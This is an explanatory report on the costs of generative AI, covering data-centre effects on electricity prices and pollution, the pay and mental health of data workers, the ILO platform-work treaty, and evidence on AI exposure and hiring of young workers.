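AI can also reduce energy use elsewhere. The IEA estimates that existing applications could save over 13 exajoules (roughly 3,700 TWh) a year by 2035. This is about 3% of the energy that homes, businesses, industry and transport use, and three times what the agency expects data centres to use that year.

This is a potential saving, not a forecast. The IEA extrapolated from well-documented cases to whole industries, and assumed that companies would overcome shortages of data, digital equipment and skilled staff. Cheaper energy services could also lead people to use more of them, which would reduce the saving. For example, if AI makes driving cheaper, people may drive more.

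Very little of the potential saving requires chatbots. In eight European countries, an AI system adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings to relieve the grid when demand is high. A forecasting model in Chile helps the grid use more wind power, and a Brazilian steelmaker uses AI to predict temperatures in blast furnaces. Such systems are usually small and specialised, and they typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest generative models. Companies could have most of these savings without generative AI, so the savings don't directly offset its footprint. Language models may still contribute indirectly, for instance by helping engineers search technical records or write control software.

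AI could also raise energy demand by making economies grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add between 6 and 19 exajoules in 2035, on top of about 4 for data centres. Adding these figures and subtracting the possible savings from AI gives a range from a net saving of about 3 exajoules to a net increase of about 10, but the agency warns against combining estimates of such different quality. Its long-term energy scenarios include data-centre demand but leave out the possible savings and the effect of faster growth.

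## What do data centres cost the places that host them?

Data centres have raised electricity costs in the largest American power market since 2025, although in earlier years growing demand usually went with lower prices. People near some sites also face polluted air, noise or competition for water. In return, host communities get construction work, a few permanent jobs and sometimes a lot of tax revenue. Nearly all the evidence covers data centres in general, because household bills don't separate the effect of generative AI from that of other computing.

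### How one large customer changes everyone's price

The price of electricity has to cover fuel and fixed costs, such as power stations and lines. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $800 million a year and sells 10 billion kWh, each requiring 4 cents of fuel. The average price is 12 cents per kWh. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kWh. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the utility spreads the same fixed costs over more sales, and the average price falls to about 10.7 cents.

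If the utility must instead spend an extra $400 million a year on new plants and lines, and divides the cost among all its customers, the average rises to 14 cents. The break-even point in this example is $160 million a year. If the data centre covered the whole $400 million, everyone else would still pay 10.7 cents.

A data centre can raise wholesale electricity prices even if it pays for its own connection. The most expensive power station needed at a given moment sets the price for all the others, so extra demand can raise the price of every kilowatt-hour until someone builds new plants.

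### Prices up to 2024

In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared price changes across the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024. After accounting for factors including gas prices, rooftop solar, renewable energy mandates and California's wildfire costs, they found that a 10% increase in demand was associated with average prices 0.6 cents per kWh lower, after inflation. Much of the recent growth in costs came from replacing old lines, which utilities would have had to do anyway, and states with growing demand could spread the cost over more sales.

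The finding is about all electricity demand, not data centres in particular, and about the average price across homes, shops and factories. For households alone, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Wiser and colleagues note that the way utilities divide costs among customers has tended to favour large ones.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that a 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The estimate therefore relies on the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. The researchers argue that this length helps predict where data centres were built but has no separate connection with electricity prices, once population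 and economic output are taken into account.

The approach is clever, but it rests on an assumption nobody can fully test, and the highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of data-centre growth. Two of the three researchers also work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities. However, they used a statistical test designed for weak predictors, and it clearly ruled out a price increase over the period. This is consistent with what happened in Virginia, where data centres use more than 20% of the state's electricity but prices rose about as fast as the national average.

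Both studies stop in 2024, and both teams warn that the pattern may not last. Wiser (2025) summed up the outlook as "It could go either way" in a December 2025 presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*.

### The 2026 price rise in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale market for 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reported that wholesale power cost $136.53 per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kWh) in the first quarter of 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. The table's first-quarter figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026), and the half-year figures come from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

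| Part of the wholesale cost | Rise per MWh, first quarter | Rise per MWh, first half |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $42.90 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $14.21 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $0.94 | $1.06 |
| Other | $0.70 | $0.59 |
| Total | $58.75 | $38.34 |

"Capacity" is what customers pay power stations to be available in a future year, on top of what they pay for energy. Ostrovsky attributes "up to a quarter" of the 76% rise to data centres. That figure seems to come from the capacity row, where the increase of $14.21 is 24% of the total increase of $58.75. Data centres didn't cause all of the capacity increase, so a quarter overstates their effect on capacity payments, but it also leaves out any effect they had on the price of energy itself.

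The monitor has published a more careful estimate for the first half of the year. It recalculated the capacity auctions without data-centre demand and found that wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per MWh instead of $114.50, a difference of about $11, or 9.7% of the total. According to Utility Dive (2026), the share was 9% by the end of July, and the estimate excludes effects on energy and transmission. If suppliers passed on the $11 per MWh in full, a typical American household using 29 kWh a day would pay about $10 a month.

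Energy made up most of the 76% increase, and much of the rise in energy prices had causes other than data centres. Fuel accounted for 42% of that rise in the first quarter. Winter Storm Fern also hit that quarter, and the average wholesale cost fell from $191 in January to $85 in March. The monitor's figures imply a second-quarter rise of only about a fifth from a year earlier.

A pricing rule also contributed to higher energy prices. When power flows would exceed a line's limit, PJM's software adds a penalty to the price, by default $2,000 per MWh. These penalties were the largest single cause of higher energy prices in the first half of 2026, according to a later presentation by Monitoring Analytics (2026). Some of them were applied because PJM itself had lowered a line's limit, and the monitor considers about 94% of those incorrect. More data centres can increase congestion on the lines,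 but nobody has separated their effect on prices from the rule's.

### Paying for data centres that don't exist yet

PJM buys capacity according to a forecast of peak demand. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* explains that utilities tell PJM about large customers they expect, and that most of these have lately been data centres. According to the monitor, the forecast for the 2025/26 auction included 7,927 megawatts (MW) of data-centre demand, and the one for 2028/29 included 21,470 MW. Customers can therefore pay more because of data centres that have not yet been built.

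The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that, by the monitor's analysis, speculative forecasts raised the capacity price in an earlier auction by 61%, while existing and committed data centres raised it by 4%. The association, whose members buy a lot of electricity, also says that forecasts for unbuilt centres could cost customers over $47 billion in three years. That looks like a misreading, because the monitor's July figures imply that $47 billion was the total of all capacity charges in three auctions, of which data centres, built and unbuilt, caused about $23 billion.

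Mahesh, Ontiveros and Pandey (2026), in *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?*, blame PJM's poor market design more than the data centres. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industry, calculates that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing power stations by about 4 gigawatts (GW), which made the shortage look worse and cost customers about $12 billion. Texas, the usual comparison, has also attracted many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. Ostrovsky notes that its prices rose much less, in line with the national average.

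Both sides agree that forecasts of data-centre demand raised PJM's capacity prices, but they dispute whether PJM should have believed those forecasts. The answer matters for deciding what to fix, though a household pays the same either way. The monitor calls the effects on customers "very large" and "not reversible", as quoted in E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026).

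High prices have so far attracted little of the new generation that is supposed to bring them down eventually. Only 525 MW of new generation cleared the July 2026 auction, about half as much as six months earlier, according to Fortune (2026). PJM's peak demand that month reached a record 168.2 GW.

Electricity in Texas may not stay cheap either. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 projects announced there, which would need 38.9 GW by 2030. In a representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or roughly $14 a month for a household using 29 kWh a day. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and new transmission lines 32%. Developers cancel or shrink many announced projects, so the real increase could be much smaller.

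### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, didn't wait for a full grid connection for its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It brought in gas turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls. Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease. In 2025, University of Tennessee researchers working for TIME magazine found that levels of the gas spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived, according to Ostrovsky.

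The timing makes it likely that the turbines contributed, but not how much. Traffic and other industry also emit nitrogen dioxide, and its concentration changes with the weather. To isolate the turbines' share, researchers would need emissions data from the turbines and air measurements from upwind and downwind of the site. A rise in concentration also doesn't show how many people became ill. The county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

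The main court case concerns a second site, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power Colossus 2. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. According to the complaint, xAI installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 by April, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP estimates that they could emit roughly 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

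xAI's defence relies on Mississippi's environmental regulator, which told the company in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit. Each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months, so the regulator classed them as mobile and temporary. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the relevant rules and that the regulator's view doesn't bind the court. She refused to dismiss the case, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

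The federal government has tried to stop the lawsuit. The court rejected one attempt on 19 October, and Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the Justice Department claims the power to end the case. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that residents have also proposed a class action over noise, which they say has reduced their quality of life and home values.

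Most data centres have no such plant next door, but the power stations that supply them also pollute. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that this pollution could cost Americans more than $20 billion a year by 2030. They projected the emissions from data centres' electricity and backup generators and used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where the pollution would spread and how much illness and death it would cause. They then put a dollar value on each outcome.

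The $20 billion figure is the upper end of the range and assumes rapid growth in data centres. It also depends on how clean power stations become and on the value assigned to an early death, which typically makes up most of such totals. Much of the harm would fall on people downwind, often in other states, who get no tax revenue from the data centres.

### Ireland, Uruguay and Querétaro

Ireland has some of the best national records of data centres' electricity use, because its Central Statistics Office works from meter readings. Data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, compared with 1.5% to 2% worldwide. In 2023 they used more electricity than all the homes in Ireland's towns and cities. Demand around Dublin was so high that the grid operator restricted new connections there, which affects other businesses that want power as well as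 data-centre developers.

In 2023, during Uruguay's worst drought in decades, the public learned that a data centre Google proposed near Montevideo would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. After protests, Google redesigned the project with air cooling. The original figure still circulates and is the best known from Uruguay, although Google never built that version. The protests may well have saved the water but led to somewhat higher electricity use.

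Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all opened cloud regions since 2024 in Querétaro, a dry state in central Mexico, and more projects are planned. Residents who have lived through severe drought fear for their water supply, while the industry replies that many data centres use closed cooling systems that consume little water. Establishing how much water the operating sites use would require metered figures for each site, and separate figures for the power stations that supply them.

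### Jobs and tax revenue

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission examined their economic effects in 2024. A typical large building employed about 50 people full-time once it was running, roughly half of them contractors. Construction employed up to about 1,500 workers at the busiest point, but the work lasted only a year or so. A county that keeps approving new projects can have construction work for years.

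Tax revenue is the stronger argument for hosting data centres. In the five Virginia localities with established data-centre industries, taxes on data-centre buildings and equipment provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. Servers are expensive and companies replace them every few years, so a county that taxes equipment keeps collecting revenue, and data centres need few schools or other services. But the state gives up some revenue through its sales tax exemption for data centres, which was worth $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The county and the state can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre, and people in the next county may get the noise or the power lines without the revenue.

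### Who has to pay now

Opposition and higher bills have produced three kinds of response: bans, special electricity tariffs and voluntary promises. Many are not yet in force.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Local moratoria on new data centres | In force in numerous US cities and towns |
| Statewide ban in Maryland | Under consideration in June 2026 |
| AEP Ohio's data-centre tariff | In force since July 2025 |
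| Dominion Energy's new rate class in Virginia | Approved, starts in January 2027 |
| White House "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" | Signed by seven technology companies in March 2026 |
| Separate PJM capacity auction for data centres | Proposed by the market monitor |

Local moratoria have advanced further than state bans, which Watten and colleagues describe only as introduced bills. The Maryland proposal followed a rise in average household electricity rates from 14.46 cents per kWh in 2022 to 20.08 cents in February 2026, according to *Don't Blame Data Centers for PJM's Failures* (Klymova, 2026). Klymova, writing for a taxpayers' advocacy group, thinks lawmakers are wrong to blame data centres for the increase.

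The special tariffs mainly protect other customers from paying for lines and plants that a data centre asks for and then doesn't use. In Ohio, a new large data centre must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. This also discourages speculative requests. AEP Ohio's list of proposed projects shrank by more than half after regulators approved the tariff, which suggests that many were never firm plans.

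The White House pledge is a promise by companies, and it is too early to tell whether it will lower household bills. Even a company that pays for every line and substation it needs can push up wholesale prices, which cause about two-thirds of the increase in the Texas model. The monitor's proposed auction would address part of that by making data centres buy their own capacity. Zhou and colleagues calculate that building gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase for Texas households from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh, but this would also put more gas turbines near the people who live there.

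## What is known about the pay and health of data workers?

In surveys from Kenya, the best-documented country, data workers typically earn less than the national average wage. Between a quarter and a half of people who moderate harmful material report symptoms that suggest a psychological disorder, depending on the survey and the symptom. Most of these samples are small, and unions, campaigners or employers helped recruit many respondents. The health research mainly covers social media moderators, whose work overlaps with data work for generative AI but isn't the same.

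### What data workers do

An LLM that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers need examples of what they want. Some data workers write answers for the LLM to imitate. Others rank several answers to the same question. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the LLM to give answers that this second model rates highly. Workers also label passages and images as violent, sexual or hateful to train a filter to recognise similar material.

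Testers called red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a cycle in which the tester gets around the model's safety rules, records the output and how harmful it could be, and starts again. Unlike moderators, who judge what other people have posted, red-teamers have to think up the abusive requests themselves.

One person often does several of these jobs. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. Of these, 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content, 52 cleaned data and 33 checked user preferences.

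### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies usually buy data work from a contractor, which may be an outsourcing firm with offices and managers or an online platform that distributes tasks through software. The contractor may subcontract some of the work, and each firm in the chain keeps part of what the AI company pays.

Data workers are hard to count. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025), produced with a union of content moderators, maps 17 data labour firms that together operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Firms change their names, hire remote workers in countries where they have no office, or describe their business as call centres. Someone whose contract says "customer service representative" may label data, moderate posts and answer customers in the same job, so official employment statistics could easily miss the data work.

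Workers' answers about who employed them can also be ambiguous. In the survey by Wilson and colleagues, 79 people said they had worked directly for a major technology company, and 51 named OpenAI. Some of those 51 may have worked through a contractor, since some respondents to the survey by Pidoux and colleagues named both an outsourcing firm and its client.

Pidoux and colleagues know of no official count of data workers in Africa. The World Bank estimated that the world had between 154 and 435 million platform workers in 2023, according to WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, but nobody knows what share of them work on generative AI. The leading AI companies don't publish how many hours of human work go into a model or what the workers earned, so there is no labour figure to compare with the estimates of energy per request.

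### Sama and OpenAI

One set of contracts became public in January 2023, when TIME magazine reported on work that Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, had done for OpenAI in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which OpenAI used to build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52.

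Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Workers told TIME that counselling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said that individual and group sessions were available. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

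The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. At $12.50 an hour, that would pay for 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Information about the labour behind a chatbot is rare, and these contracts cover only one filter.

The main Kenyan court cases since then concern Facebook, whose posts Sama also moderated. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the country's courts could hear claims against Facebook's owner, Meta, but it didn't decide whether Meta had broken the law. Outside Kenya, a Spanish court found that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, and Meta settled a case over psychological injuries (Spence and DeMarco, 2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*).

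Kenyan workers also helped to form the African Content Moderators Union. Five of its committee members co-wrote the study by Pidoux and colleagues and believe they lost their jobs because of their campaigning. Two of the five lost their jobs when their project moved from Sama to a rival contractor, Majorel. Clients can switch contractors, which limits what a union can win from any one of them.

Disputes have spread to richer countries. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic fired US workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions while working to improve Google's Gemini models. In January 2026, workers in Dublin went on strike at Covalen, a company whose services for Meta include AI training.

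### Pay, hours and job security

Wilson and colleagues reached their respondents through a messaging channel run by a Kenyan workers' collective. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone earning $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour, less than the lowest rate in TIME's report. Sixty people saw graphic material every day, but those with greater exposure weren't paid more.

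Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 people through the moderators' union. Most were former moderators in Kenya, and 67 were unemployed. Of the 58 who answered the question on pay, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month and nine earned more. Fifteen of 63 people had contracts of less than three months, and seven had no contract. While 27 of 61 people had contracts for more than eight hours a day, 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight hours.

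These two surveys are not fully independent. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama labeller, co-wrote both. Both also recruited through organisations that campaign for better conditions, so some people may have answered both, and dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to reply. The surveys compare pay with a national average, but better comparisons would be the legal minimum for the job and a living wage, which is what a household needs for a decent standard of living.

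Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, checks pay against local minimum wages and scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In its ratings of 15 online platforms, Fairwork (2023) gave no platform more than five points, and 12 got three or fewer. Only ComeUp and Terawork, both general freelance marketplaces, earned the point for ensuring that workers made at least the local minimum wage, and both had changed their policies to do so. Fairwork awards a point only if it finds evidence that a platform meets the standard, so a low score may reflect missing evidence as well as bad conditions.

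The next edition, by Fairwork (2025), covered 16 platforms, including two that offer data work, Remotasks and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Fairwork has also assessed individual suppliers of AI training data. Its report on Appen, which draws on research in the Philippines, lists changes the company made. According to SOMO, an investigation in the Philippines by the news site Equal Times found workers for the data company Scale AI who reported pay below the legal minimum and no health insurance or paid leave. They were labelling data for Google's self-driving cars, not for a chatbot.

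Low hourly pay is less of a problem for data workers in the United States, but unpaid time can reduce what they earn per hour. A survey of US data workers by CWA, a union for communications workers, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. The union multiplies these to get $22,620 a year, assuming 52 weeks of work. Only 30% of respondents said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. If someone paid for 29 hours also spent five unpaid hours waiting for tasks, their effective wage would fall from $15 to about $12.80 an hour.

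AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers in their own fields, and recruiters advertise much higher rates for this work. Advertised rates don't show how many hours people get or how long the work lasts. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a study of well-paid data workers. Its sample includes 26 data labellers and technical support staff in the Seattle area, about half of whom earned more than $90,000 a year. They weren't necessarily training LLMs, but their pay shows that the wages in Nairobi poorly represent the whole occupation.

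### Psychological symptoms

Since 2013, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis has recognised that people can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from disturbing images they see repeatedly at work. Gauthier and colleagues tested for PTSD in two samples, while Spence and DeMarco measured general distress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which offered them training in coping skills.

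| Study | Who took part | How researchers reached them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | Emails to contractors linked to a major technology company | 26% had probable PTSD and 49% probable depression, by questionnaire |
| Gauthier and colleagues, Seattle | 19 moderators and 26 labellers or support staff | Emails, social media and flyers | Interviewers diagnosed PTSD in one moderator and none of the others |
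| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | A link that the company's staff passed on | 24% had moderate to severe distress |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 moderators at TaskUs | Repeated surveys of employees | No significant rise in trauma symptoms, slightly more burnout |

The Seattle study is the only one of these with a comparison group, and its results are a reason for some caution about the others. Five of the 19 moderators scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Questionnaires are a screening tool, so the 26% in the international sample may also be well above the share who would be diagnosed. On the depression questionnaire, 42% of the moderators scored above the cut-off, but so did 31% of the comparison group.

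Gauthier and colleagues found much more severe PTSD symptoms in moderators than in the comparison group when they interviewed them. Part of this gap comes from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators met that condition through their work, compared with one of the 26 people in the comparison group. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. That result doesn't have the same flaw, but because the comparison group was so small, the ratio probably depends on one or two cases in it.

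How moderators are recruited may also affect the results. In an earlier survey of anonymous online volunteers, 35% of moderators had moderate to severe distress, 10 percentage points more than Spence and DeMarco found when most of a company's moderators took part. Moderators in distress may be more likely to volunteer for a study of their health. But the company's moderators were also younger and newer to the job, and some may have been wary of a survey that reached them through their employer.

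The evidence on exposure to distressing material is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that people who saw such material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of distress than those who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure in their international sample. Negative thoughts predicted symptoms much better, but thoughts such as "I am a failure" are so close to depression that they do little to explain it. A poorer workplace culture was also associated with more depression, though depressed people may judge their workplace more harshly.

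The TaskUs study could in principle show whether symptoms develop over time, but only 131 of the 311 moderators had results for the final period, 11 to 16 months into the job. Those 131 started with an average trauma score of 20.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. The published averages imply that the others started at about 21.8, so the moderators without final results were already slightly worse off at the start. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk, and its own researchers ran the study without a control group. The result is reassuring about the moderators who stayed, but it doesn't show that the training protected them.

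Researchers know even less about people who label text for LLMs or test the models. Reading text may be less distressing than watching video, or testers may find inventing abuse more distressing than reading it. To find out, researchers would need to conduct diagnostic interviews with a large group of these workers and with similar people in ordinary office jobs, ideally beginning before they start their jobs.

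Researchers can use workers' own investigations to help decide what to ask in such a study. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany worked with their colleagues to research conditions in their workplaces. Their topics include drug dependency among moderators and the experiences of migrant women at Sama. The accounts describe problems that a questionnaire might miss, but they can't show how common those problems are.

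### Local wages or the buyer's standards?

Some people defend low pay because it beats the local alternatives. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34, and data work brings income to places with few formal jobs. Moderation can also be better than other outsourced work. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Pidoux and colleagues write that data workers object to their conditions rather than to the work itself.

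But Wilson and colleagues point out that a shortage of jobs also weakens workers' bargaining power, so people may accept unfair terms. Contractors that compete on price can't easily raise standards alone, but Pidoux and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that conditions can improve when clients demand it.

Universities face the same choice when they hire data workers. *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of labelled YouTube comments, is unusual because the researchers published what they paid. The institution set its rates by country and level of consultant, so the nine annotators earned about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya. At 22 working days a month, the Kenyan rates come to between $230 and $306, close to the most common monthly pay band in the survey by Wilson and colleagues.

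A dollar buys more in Nairobi than in San Francisco, so there is a reasonable case for different wages, provided that they cover the local cost of living. Different health protections are much harder to justify, because a description of child abuse is just as disturbing in either city. Counselling, the right to stop and limits on exposure should therefore meet the buyer's standards wherever the worker lives.

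### The new treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The treaty covers online data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi and delivery work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained.

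The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) gives all platform workers the right to a safe workplace and to bargain collectively, whether or not they are employees. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, though governments should consider extending it to the self-employed. This leaves a large gap in protection for data workers whose platforms treat them as independent contractors. According to OnLabor, a website on labour law, the dispute over minimum pay for the self-employed is likely to continue in each country.

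Under the Convention, the law of the country where people work should also preferably govern their terms, which favours local standards over the buyer's. Where a platform uses intermediaries, governments must decide who is responsible for what. An AI company that only buys the finished labels has no duties of its own under the Convention. The definition of a platform requires automated decision-making, so an office where human managers assign the work, like Sama's, may not count as one. Ordinary employment law should already protect its staff.

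Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, asked for the convention to mention mental health, limit non-disclosure agreements and count waiting and training as paid time. The final text does none of these, although its general duty to prevent work-related illness could cover psychological harm. Negotiators also ran out of time to finish a separate recommendation with more detailed guidance.

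The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

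## How are harms to jobs, creative work and users measured?

In the United States and France, companies have cut their hiring of young people most sharply in the jobs that generative AI is best able to do. AI has not clearly reduced total employment in either country, and researchers disagree about how much of the drop in hiring it caused. Clients on freelance platforms have also asked for less writing and design work. Harm to users is the hardest of the three to measure, because lawsuits and lists of incidents don't show how common a harm is.

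### Rating an occupation's exposure to AI

AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so increase demand for them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) by the French Treasury (DG Trésor). The Treasury reports that 62% of French people think AI puts jobs at risk, but that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

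Most studies begin by rating how "exposed" each occupation is. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. In simplified form, the score that economists use most is:

exposure = (tasks an LLM could speed up alone + ½ × tasks that also need extra software) ÷ all tasks

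If an LLM alone could speed up six of an occupation's 20 tasks, and could speed up another eight with extra software, which each count as half, the occupation's score is (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.5. A high score doesn't mean that a job will disappear, because halving the time a task takes may just as easily help a worker as replace one.

### What American payrolls show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) matched these scores to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

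Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment at these firms grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group.

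The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on what people ask its Claude models to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the best evidence in the study that AI contributed to the fall, because a general slowdown in office hiring wouldn't obviously follow that pattern.

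### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and firms that stop expanding usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off. Many firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer recruits afterwards. If either change affected firms with many AI-exposed jobs more than other firms, hiring of young people into those jobs would have fallen even without AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that, for reasons like these, the diagnosis of an AI effect is flawed.

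Researchers can test such explanations by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, in firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap by June 2026 |
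|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this test. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

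Pandemic over-hiring explains more of the fall in employment. During the pandemic, employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal wouldn't do. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference to the fall.

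Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt the prospects of new graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires from four English-speaking countries and found that the effect of AI exposure largely disappears after accounting for remote work, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. Lambert and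 Schindler relied on online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, which may explain the difference.

The most serious doubt is about the size of the gap. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP records but by only about 2 points in a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The national effect could therefore be much smaller than 19%, at least up to 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them.

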